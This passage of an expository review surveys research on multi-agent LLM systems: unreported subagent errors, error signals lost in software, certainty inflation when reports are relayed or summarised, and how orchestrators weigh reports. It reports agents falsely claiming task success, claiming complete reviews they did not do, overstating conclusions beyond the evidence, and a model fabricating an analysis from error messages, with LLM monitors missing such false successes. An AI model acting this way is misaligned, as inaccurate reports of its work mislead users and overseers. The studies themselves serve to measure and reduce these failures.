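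Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, and they give no general rates. Analysis agents did much of the tagging, and people checked the tags that mattered most. Each model ran in software suited to it, so the study can't fully separate the model's effect from the software's. In the commercial scenarios, an agent may have had good reason to withhold something, such as the highest price its client would pay.

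### Errors that no other agent acts on

In programming, unreported errors seem to be a smaller problem than errors that are not followed up. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with subagents available and once without. Two annotators independently compared each of the 1,062 runs with subagents available to the same system's attempt at the task without them, agreeing with a kappa of 0.77. They found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns in 650 runs.

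| Pattern | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Lossy hand-off | 1 | 0.1% |
| Missing return from a verifier | 17 | 2.1% |
| Claim of completion without full checks | 18 | 2.2% |
| Incomplete brief for a subagent | 23 | 2.9% |
| No takeover of a subagent's failed work | 42 | 5.2% |
| Subagent stopped before it finished | 128 | 15.9% |

The annotators labelled only one hand-off as lossy. In the 17 cases of a missing return, the system had started a check but did not get the result in time to use it. Most often, agents overwrote each other's files or started so many subagents that they ran out of time, and these problems had little to do with reports.

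In one run, Claude Code had a subagent search for inputs that would break a newly translated program. A usage limit interrupted the subagent, and the main agent neither restarted it nor did the search itself. The program passed 147 of its 148 tests, so the unfinished search seems to have done little harm. In another run, Kimi Code had identified that its program's error messages were simpler than the task required. It tested only the normal output and exit codes, then declared the work complete.

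A third run shows how a missing report can do more damage. Kimi Code assigned 20 subagents to rebuild a program for processing genetic sequences. The main agent assumed that they had up to two hours, but the whole task had a limit of 40 minutes. It waited for all of them to finish, and time ran out after only two had reported. One subagent had never written its command, and the final program passed 92 of 440 tests. No report had misled the main agent, but it did not look at the unfinished work while there was still time to take over.

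Debates between agents also go wrong after the first error. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), small teams of agents answered questions independently, read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The teams usually had three, five or seven agents and used open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. The researchers labelled the failures in the 3,211 wrong attempts that lasted more than one round. In 94.9% of these, the agents failed to recover from an error, and in 83.4% they reached agreement in a faulty way.

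A debate that ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover, so a figure as high as 94.9% is to be expected. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors appeared in about 35% of both groups. Recovery failures appeared in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. Differences in the labeling prompts may explain part of that gap. The prompt for failed debates was worded on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful debates did not reveal the outcome.

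Even when an agent expressed doubt, the debates did not always resolve it. Sometimes an agent that had answered "unknown" either did so again in a later round or copied another agent's answer without engaging with the evidence for it. Copying gave that answer an extra vote from an agent that had said it did not know. In debates with seven agents, this failure to deal with an abstention appeared in 37.3% of those that failed and 20.9% of the others. Groups also overruled an initially correct minority in 13.5% of debates and adopted its answer in only 5.8%.

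Larger teams did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate, but giving agents access to source material cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. This fits Ao and colleagues' proof that extra agents cannot make up for evidence that none of them has. People who labelled 200 of the failed debates mostly agreed with the automatic labels. Pitre and colleagues studied discussions between equals, so their percentages can't be applied to an orchestrator that receives a single report from each subagent.

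### What labels can and cannot detect

Taken at face value, these studies suggest that agents rarely withhold information. Withheld information accounts for 0.85% of failures in MAST, and lossy hand-offs account for 0.1% in the programming study. These percentages are hard to compare because each depends on how many other failures the annotators labelled. Finding hundreds of overwritten files, for example, lowers the share of every other kind of failure. In counts by run, o1 found withheld information in two of the 400 runs with open models, and Li and colleagues found a lossy hand-off in one of 1,062.

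The tasks also differ in what the orchestrator can check. A programming subagent leaves its work in files that the orchestrator can open, run and test, so the orchestrator may still find a problem that the report omits. In the supplier example, the orchestrator had only the report. A low rate of lossy hand-offs in programming is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in research tasks, where subagents mainly return claims.

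The biggest difficulty is that a lost doubt may leave nothing to label. To mark a case of withholding, an annotator needs to see that an agent had information another agent needed and left it out of its message. An annotator can see this in the phone agent's trace, because the agent had access to documentation that gave the username format. But when an agent picks one of several nearly tied search queries, as in Shi and colleagues' example, its trace contains only the chosen query unless the system records the probabilities. The 46 Codex runs without a message are similar, because an observer who doesn't know what information the other agents had can't establish that the lead should have asked.

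A rough calculation shows how far a count of labels could fall short. Suppose that agents lose an important doubt in 10% of runs, that one in ten of those doubts leaves a recognisable sign in the trace, and that the labeller notices 77% of the signs, which was o1's overall rate in MAST. The labels would then appear in

$$0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.77 = 0.0077,$$

or about 0.8% of runs. The first two numbers are invented. They show only that a labelled rate below 1% is compatible with a much higher rate of loss. It is also compatible with a true rate of 1% in which nearly every case is visible, and the labels alone can't settle which is closer to the truth.

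Long traces make the annotator's job even harder. The MAST traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and the six experts spent a little over 20 hours each on 150 of them. Even if no two experts read the same trace, that allows about 50 minutes per trace. They could hardly have missed a string of failed logins, but they could easily have overlooked a caveat that appeared only once, in line 9,000, or a hedge that disappeared when one agent rewrote another's message.

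Researchers find more unreported errors when they can compare an agent's words with an independent record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) did this with AppWorld, the set of simulated apps in which the phone agent failed to log in. The state of the apps' databases shows whether an agent completed its task. In designs where agents explicitly declare that they have finished, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. The rates for individual models on the study's two benchmarks ranged from 13% to 89%. These figures show how common unreported failures can be when a study can detect them reliably, but they concern claims about whole tasks and don't measure what subagents leave out of their reports.

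Monitoring systems usually have a language model read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. These judges often missed false successes, because the agents behaved in ways that the judges tended to reward. Much simpler statistical classifiers detected false successes reliably within each benchmark. So the text of a trace can contain signs of an unreported failure that a reader overlooks.

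Mistakes are also easier to find in hindsight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the original mistake. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the mistake. In 90% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the trace contained evidence against the mistake that the agents did not use. An annotator can search for such evidence because they know what went wrong, whereas an agent in the middle of the task has no such prompt to look.

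Automatic methods have trouble identifying which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), orchestrators and planners caused between 18% and 29% of failures. When a failure began with Magentic-One's orchestrator, automatic methods named the right agent only 38% of the time. They did even worse on a system called Captain-Agent, possibly because Magentic-One's orchestrator often goes wrong while changing its plan after a stalled search, which is easy to see in the log. An orchestrator's failure to ask a question is not as visible there.

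### How software hides an error

The programs that connect agents can lose errors too. This causes a silent failure, in which the system reports normal operation or success even though something has gone wrong. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gives the example of a task that goes to the wrong agent and still produces a plausible answer.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such failures, all from a single personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its owner messages and daily digests. Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. In those incidents, an error signal failed to reach a person in usable form at least 28 times.

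The simplest way to lose an error is to leave it out of the report. The assistant had a daily audit that ran many small checks and summarized the results. Each check could end in "pass", "fail" or "error", where "error" meant that the check itself had crashed, but the summary counted only failures. If some checks crashed and none failed, the audit reported that all its rules held, even though it had not tested some of them. In a related case, 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field and an empty check always passes.

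Errors can also become diluted as they pass from one program to the next. For two days in a row, the assistant's evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider was unavailable, and earlier jobs had used up the free allowance of the backup provider. The backup's reply contained this explanation, but the owner never saw it:

| Program | What it received | What it passed on |
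|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The provider's reply, including the cause | A general 502 error with the cause in its body |
| Proxy | The 502 error and its body | The short error text, without the body |
| Client | The short error text | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

Each program behaved reasonably enough in isolation. The owner received an error message, but it didn't indicate what to do about the failure. If it had included the cause, the owner could have raised the allowance or moved some jobs to another provider.

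Fabrication begins when a language model receives an error as input. In Wu's best example, a nightly job looked for themes in about 290 notes. One set of model calls extracted findings, and a later call combined the findings, much as an orchestrator combines its subagents' reports.

One night, the notes included a malformed character from a web page. The program that prepared requests to the model crashed on it and sent an incomplete request, which the adapter rejected with an error. A logging function printed the error to standard output, which another program was reading to collect the model's findings, so the findings file filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

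The model that combined the findings had instructions to look for connections between fields. When it received error messages, it wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where developers share AI models). The system sent the analysis to its owner in a routine digest, and no test or alarm flagged the error.

In this case the text of the error was passed on unchanged, but it arrived where findings belonged, so the information that it was an error was lost. Wu's most important repair was one short instruction in the code that made the logging function print its messages to the separate channel for errors. He also added protection against malformed characters and added warnings to the prompts.

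A program without a model can also produce this kind of fabrication. When the model call in a weekly review failed, a simple backup program filled the review with leftover headings from other files and recorded that a model had written it. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

In the longest unreported failure, backups to an external disk kept failing for 60 days because the operating system had denied the backup job permission to use the disk. The operating system had also blocked several of the tools Wu was using to investigate. These returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as "normal". In the supplier example, a subagent would make the same mistake if it treated the failed registry page as a search with no results, so reports need to record failed searches separately from searches that found nothing.

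Wu sorts the 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice. Five involved swallowing or dilution, four involved fabrication, eight came from forgotten steps or diagnostic tools that did not work, four from mistaken design assumptions, and one from a quirk of the operating system. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 software tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and concluded that the existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them.

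These numbers describe one assistant with one owner over eight weeks. Another system might have a very different mix of failures, and few owners spend half an hour a week looking for problems in their assistant's messages, as Wu did. He classified the incidents with the Claude model that had helped build the system and drafted the study, and no independent annotator checked their work. The count also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so 60 days is the longest silence only among the failures that were found. The mechanisms are easier to generalise than the frequencies, because status filters, shortened error messages and shared output channels are common in ordinary software.

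## How relaying and summarising change stated certainty

Even if a subagent reports its doubt, the orchestrator usually rewrites the report, often more briefly. If the subagent in the supplier case had written, "The supplier appears to be certified, but I could not confirm it," the orchestrator might have restated this as "The supplier is certified." This is certainty inflation, because the claim now sounds more certain although nobody has found new evidence. Rewriting can also make a claim sound less certain than it did in the source.

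### How to measure the change

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite sentences while keeping their meaning, then checked whether each rewrite sounded as certain as its source. If $c(x)$ is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change from source $x_o$ to rewrite $x_M$ is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which $\delta$ is not zero, which equals the share of rises ($\delta > 0$) plus the share of falls ($\delta < 0$).

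Estimating $\delta$ is the hard part. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to score one text at a time, but these gave almost the top score to anything fairly confident. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts side by side. Without being told which was the original, it chose from five options ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If it picked a different text each time, the pair counted as a tie.

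To validate the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the pairs. The judge's correlation with their consensus was 0.47, while the average person's correlation with the consensus of the others was 0.34. So the judge matches the consensus at least as well as one person picked at random. However, people agreed with each other only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so there is often no clear answer as to which of two sentences sounds surer.

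The judge also reports some differences that may not exist. In an early test with a slightly different prompt, it compared 100 pairs that a model had written to be equally certain, and it reported a rise in nine and a fall in four. When the difference was deliberate, it identified 91 of 100 rises and 99 of 100 falls. Some of the distortion in the main results is therefore probably noise, and the noise may lean towards rises. But the model that wrote the "equal" pairs may have introduced some of the rises itself.

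### How often models change certainty

The source texts were 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased all 1,197 sentences. They also rewrote the scientific sentences for *The New York Times* and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, and how many raised it for each one that lowered it.

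| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
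| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it in both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano did so only with X-ray reports, and Llama lowered certainty in those reports more often than it raised it.

One X-ray report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might begin treating a disease that the radiologist had suggested only as a possibility.

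The news task gives the highest figures, but it is the least like an orchestrator's work because its prompt encourages a journalistic style. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". By the same measure, 23.9% of journalists' published versions of these findings also differed from the papers in certainty, although the journalists were not given the same instructions. Plain paraphrasing is a fairer comparison with an orchestrator's work, and the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences they paraphrased.

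Most of these changes are small. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge called "clearly" different, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A small change can matter if it removes the only hedge, since Liu and Cohan's results suggest that an orchestrator's decision depends more on whether a hedge is present than on which hedge is used. Changing "may" to "might" would probably not affect the decision.

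Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of its news sentences, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5.4 nano. The direction of the change could also depend on the task. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its news sentences and lowered it in 31.0%, but when it paraphrased X-ray reports, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in 2.8%. An engineer therefore can't correct a model's output by assuming that it always overstates certainty by the same amount. All of these models are older than today's best.

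Models changed certainty less often in whole documents than in single sentences, but a larger share of the changes were increases. The models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and also summarised each in one sentence. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Summarising an abstract is closer to an orchestrator's work than rewriting a single sentence is. But people have not validated the judge on whole documents, where it must also match up the claims before comparing them.

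Nobody has established why models do this. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model tends to strengthen claims it already treats as true, and found no meaningful link. They suggest that models may have learned the conventions of each kind of writing, such as the confident tone of science news, or that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers. They did not test either explanation.

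### Repeated rewriting, prompts and sampling

A result may pass through several agents before reaching a person. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. With scientific sentences, nearly all the change in certainty came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences that lost certainty stayed roughly level for all the models.

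One X-ray report began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). A later version said that effusions "may be present", and the next removed the doubt by saying that they "are present". "Could be" and "may be" mean nearly the same thing, so a check comparing only the first two wordings would probably have found nothing wrong. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific ones, so they may have had more doubt to lose. Claude Code's limit of five levels of subagents would allow about as many restatements as this experiment used.

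Asking a model to preserve certainty only partly works. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, not to invent anything, and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, the average share of rewrites that sounded more or less certain than their sources fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so they roughly balance across a large set of rewrites. But an orchestrator relies on individual reports, and an overstatement in one does not cancel an understatement in another.

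Greedy decoding increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by raising stated certainty more often. Under greedy decoding, a model always picks the most probable next word instead of sampling from several likely ones. So the firmer wording is often the model's most probable wording, rather than a result of random sampling.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found the opposite effect for a related problem in an earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They analysed 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025, and looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a result about some patients that became a statement about patients in general. They also counted changes from past to present tense, like the change from "was certified" to "is certified" in the supplier case. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at the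 least random setting than at a typical one. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because breadth is different from certainty and the models were different, but they do mean that a less random setting is not a dependable remedy.

A general request for accuracy does not reliably prevent models from overgeneralising when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The models' summaries of medical articles were also nearly five times as likely as expert-written ones to contain broad conclusions. Summaries by the Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

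### A hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains. Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Its message went to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The researchers repeated each chain 100 times. Each copy saw only the previous message, so anything one copy left out was unavailable to all later copies.

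One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 items in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations, claims and hedges. An average of 8.8 items remained at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable. The name of the city always survived, and the cost of the project usually did. About half of the hedges disappeared after one step. When the last copy had to write for a human reader instead of another agent, the number of items hardly changed, because that copy had no source from which to restore the lost ones.

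The first step is the most relevant to an orchestrator, because a subagent's report may pass through only one or two relays. But the half-life of hedges is based on just two phrases in one article: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and a statement that the mayor "acknowledged concerns".

Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that the chain inflates certainty, because hedges disappear while many of the facts remain. That follows only if the hedged claim survives without its hedge. The three claims they tracked, which included the councilman's objection to the timeline, also had a half-life of one step. If a relay drops his whole argument about costs, no claim is left to sound too certain, but the reader loses an objection, which may be just as serious.

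Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty directly, using ten short texts they wrote about artificial sweeteners and weight control. The texts had the same factual content, but their tone ranged from "tentative" and "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, they started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten had converged near 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5%. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60.

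The assertive texts moved further than the hedged ones, which Ghafouri and Ferrara read as a sign that the model penalises overclaiming more than hedging. A simpler explanation is that the assertive texts started further from 4.4. The most assertive text started 2.8 points above it, and the most hedged started 2.0 points below it.

It is also unclear whether 4.4 is a general default. All ten texts were about sweeteners, and the model had presumably learned something about the evidence on them in training. It may have moved each text towards a level of confidence that matched that evidence. Texts about the boiling point of water might settle at a higher score. Adjusting confidence this way would be reasonable when writing an encyclopedia entry, but not when relaying a report, whose tone should reflect what its author found.

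### Inflation or convergence

Both studies found that tentative text becomes firmer. Their results for confident text differ less than they seem to. Belem and colleagues found mostly inflation, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara found that confident text also becomes less firm.

Belem and colleagues ranked their sources by certainty and examined the lowest and highest groups separately. For scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Here too, these models moved certainty toward the middle, but they raised low certainty more often than they lowered high certainty.

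A simple model shows how one tendency could produce both results. Suppose each relay moves a text part of the way towards a default level $m$:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n + k(m - s_n), \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

Here $s_n$ is how certain the text sounds after $n$ relays, and $k$ is the share of the gap to $m$ that each relay closes. Texts below $m$ rise, and texts above it fall. The ratio of rises to falls therefore depends on where the sources start, so if two-thirds of them start below $m$, there are two rises for each fall. Ghafouri and Ferrara's set had five texts well above 4.4 and four below it, so falls outnumbered rises. The most certain texts also contained phrases such as "biological certainty" that few scientists or radiologists would write, so they had further to fall.

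Some models seem to have a real bias towards certainty, in addition to any pull towards the middle. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made about 20% of the scientific sentences that were already confident sound even more so. Repeated paraphrasing of X-ray reports also produced more and more rises in stated certainty, without a matching increase in falls.

### Why convergence is a problem for an orchestrator

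Convergence removes differences in tone that an orchestrator uses to decide which reports to trust and which to check, so it can be harmful even though a moderate tone rarely misleads anyone badly. If inflation added one point of assertiveness at every relay, a report that started at 7 would arrive at 8 and one that started at 3 would arrive at 4. The orchestrator could still tell them apart, and could learn to subtract the extra point. If both arrive near 4.4, it can't recover the difference, much as with the agent that attaches "70%" to every answer.

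The texts that started in the more assertive half of the ten still scored higher on average at the end, but the gap had shrunk from 3.06 points to 0.25, or 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve with the same spread, an orchestrator that sorted the final texts at the midpoint between the two averages would put about 59% of them in the right half, compared with 50% by guessing.

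That is too little to be useful in the earlier cost example (answers 95% or 55% reliable in equal numbers, 10 for a mistake, 2 for a check). Suppose that tone had originally separated the two kinds perfectly, and that after the relays it sorts only 59% of them correctly. An answer that sounds strong is then right with probability

$$0.59 \times 0.95 + 0.41 \times 0.55 \approx 0.79.$$

Acting on it has an expected loss of about 2.1, slightly more than that of a check, so the orchestrator's best choice is to check every answer, as it would with no information about their reliability. A working system would use far fewer than a hundred relays. A few relays would presumably preserve more of the difference, but Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts only every ten steps, so their results don't show how much.

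An orchestrator that trusts a moderate tone may not notice the loss. People seem to miss it too, since readers in a follow-up experiment rated the relayed texts as more credible than the originals.

### Deletion and rewording

A relay can lose a hedge by deleting it or by replacing it with firmer wording. Pressure to be brief naturally leads to deletion, because a summary can shorten "The supplier may be certified" to "The supplier is certified" and still cover the same subject. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that programs that compress an agent's memory treat hedges as padding for this reason, and favours storing doubt separately from the sentence.

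The library story changed mainly through deletion. It shrank from 195 words to about 50 while staying on the same topic, and most of the lost details were not replaced. The instruction asked only for "the important parts", so leaving out a hedge as unimportant was consistent with it.

Deletion could explain part of the convergence. If a relay removes "speculative" from one text and "undeniably" from another, both move towards the same plain statement. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the model as adding uncertainty to the assertive texts, but a lower score could also mean that the model removed emphasis.

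Rewording can raise stated certainty even when the text gets no shorter. Belem and colleagues examined rewrites whose length was within one word of the original. In the news task, several models still raised the certainty of about 45% to 55% of these. In a statistical analysis of all the rewrites, shorter ones were more likely to sound too certain, but length did not explain all of the news task's effect. In one series of X-ray paraphrases, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates "suggested by" the image and then infiltration "evidenced by" it. Each paraphrase replaced the hedge with another phrase, and the last phrase expresses hardly any doubt.

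Deleted hedges and strengthened hedges need different fixes. A longer word limit gives a relay room to keep hedges, but does not stop it from replacing them with firmer wording. A program that counts hedges before and after a relay could catch many deletions, but would probably miss a change from "suggested by" to "evidenced by", which only a comparison of meaning would detect.

The kind of hedge may matter too. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal ones held steady or became slightly more common. Summarising a subagent's report might therefore remove the doubt in "I think this is probably right" more easily than the doubt in "This result is unconfirmed", although the study did not test agents' reports.

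### Tests on agents' messages and reports

These relay and rewriting experiments used news stories, scientific findings, short health texts and X-ray reports, not subagents' reports to an orchestrator. Unlike the models tested, an orchestrator also has a task to complete. That might make it more careful with a doubt that affects its decision, or more inclined to drop one that gets in the way of finishing the task.

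In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short scenarios in which one agent summarises a conversation for another, in settings such as scheduling, customer support and legal work. Most of the 72 phrases they tracked were restrictions such as "do not include in the final report", because their main interest was privacy, but 14 were hedges such as "probably" and "not confirmed". A judge model scored each phrase, and each fact needed for the task, 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out.

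| Model | Hedges, ordinary hand-offs | Hedges, 25-word limit | Task facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.943 | 0.482 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.836 | 0.375 | 0.972 |

Without a tight word limit, the models kept most hedges, far more than in the library story, where hedging halved with each step. Under the 25-word limit, hedge scores fell by roughly half, but the summaries kept almost all the facts. An orchestrator that received these summaries would have the names and time of the meeting, but often no indication that it was unconfirmed.

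Most of the loss came from deletion. Under the 25-word limit, three models left out between 25% and 39% of all the tracked phrases, including the privacy restrictions, and weakened only 1% to 7%. A looser limit had much less effect. GPT-5 mini's average score for all the phrases was 0.954 in ordinary hand-offs, 0.919 with a 40-word limit and 0.690 with a 25-word limit. Anthropic's typical subagent summary is far longer, at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but it also has far more to cover, so its length alone doesn't show how much pressure there is to cut each hedge.

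Wang and colleagues also tested whether models drop these phrases because they treat them as background. They changed the label on the phrases from "context" to "instructions" without changing their wording. The average score changed by at most about 0.07, rising for some combinations of model and word limit and falling for others. Telling an agent that a caveat is important may therefore not be enough to keep it in a short summary.

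In a separate test with three hand-offs, the tracked phrases survived fairly well when each agent received the whole previous message. When agents could recall only part of it, the average score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5 mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first hand-off and the third. These figures also cover all the tracked phrases, not just hedges.

The evidence on hedges is thin because it comes from 14 phrases in invented conversations averaging 29 words. When Wang and colleagues applied their measure to 493 traces from another research group, the average score under compression was only 0.28. Those traces were also partly synthetic, and each came from a single agent.

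Agents can also overstate a result before anyone relays it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had read less than a tenth of a set of files claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An orchestrator that repeated one of these false claims word for word would mislead the user even though it hadn't changed the stated certainty.

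*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined complete reports from seven research systems on four sets of questions. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and contrary evidence. A judge then scored from 1 to 5 how far the conclusion went beyond the combined evidence. A score of 3 or more counted as a material overstatement, or "smoothing".

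Every system did this for at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The rate was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report concluded that one approach to generating images looked more promising than another. Some of the cited papers supported this, but they also contained results that favoured the other approach or held only under certain conditions. An agent looking for limits will find some for almost any conclusion, so the differences between systems are probably more informative than the absolute rates.

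These are recent systems doing the kind of work that orchestrators often delegate. But Singha Roy and colleagues compared finished reports with their sources, and did not track how stated certainty changed from one agent to the next. If a source has "may" where the final report has "is", the change could have happened when an agent read the source, when it summarised its findings, or when the system wrote the final answer. To find where it happened, researchers would need to save the message at each hand-off and compare it with the previous one.

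## How an orchestrator treats the report it receives

When a report arrives, the orchestrator has to decide how far to rely on it. *Lost in Communication*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, suggests that measuring the orchestrator's own uncertainty and looking for low confidence scores doesn't work well as a way to catch reports based on thin evidence.

In one study, a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard estimators of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models and three kinds of task: recalling facts from training, estimating quantities and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, so they were often unsure about different questions. The correlation was weak even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed, so changes made during the relay can't fully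 explain the weak correlation. The researchers call this weakening of the signal between the two agents "vanishing uncertainty".

### Why the orchestrator can be sure of a doubtful claim

Suppose the orchestrator asks how many people a supplier employs, and the subagent finds no figure and guesses. If the subagent made ten attempts, it might give ten different numbers between 300 and 900, for a semantic entropy of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. But it makes only one attempt, and reports "The supplier has 620 employees." If an engineer then asks the orchestrator the same question ten times, it will probably answer 620 every time, for an entropy of 0. Neither this entropy nor the orchestrator's token probabilities reflect the subagent's uncertainty.

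The subagent's and the orchestrator's calculations of uncertainty are both correct, but they measure different things. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer, $e$ the subagent's evidence and $m$ its report. The subagent's uncertainty is the spread of $p(y \mid x, e)$, and the orchestrator's is the spread of $p(y \mid x, m)$. Once the report contains an answer, the orchestrator's uncertainty mostly reflects how clearly the report states it.

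The orchestrator's uncertainty can still be informative. It may rise when a report is vague, when two reports conflict, or when a claim contradicts what the model learned in training, such as a claim that a small workshop has 90,000 employees. Shi and colleagues call this re-estimation and distinguish it from propagation, in which the subagent's own uncertainty signal reaches the orchestrator. Re-estimation can't reveal a near-tie like the one between the search queries.

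Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, separate an agent's own errors from those it inherits. If the orchestrator makes a mistake of its own with probability $u$, the report is wrong with probability $r$, and the orchestrator accepts a wrong report with probability $\alpha$, then the chance that its answer is wrong is

$$r_o = 1 - (1 - u)(1 - \alpha r).$$

The weak answers in the earlier cost example were wrong 45% of the time. An orchestrator that accepts all of them and adds errors of its own 2% of the time will be wrong in about 46% of cases ($1 - 0.98 \times 0.55$). A method that detects only the orchestrator's own errors would estimate the risk at 2%. If the orchestrator rejected half of the wrong reports, the true risk would fall to about 24%.

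The formula is simplified. It treats the two kinds of error as independent and assumes that an orchestrator always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong report, although it may have no better information. It also omits the harm from rejecting correct reports. Still, when $u$ is small, most of the risk depends on $r$ and $\alpha$, and researchers can measure $\alpha$.

### How often agents accept a wrong answer

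In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a question, some evidence and a message from another agent that proposed an answer. They compared the agent's answers with and without the message. The tasks were writing database queries, answering questions that need several facts, and reading comprehension. They tested five models as the receiving agent, including GPT-4o mini and the newer Kimi K2.6.

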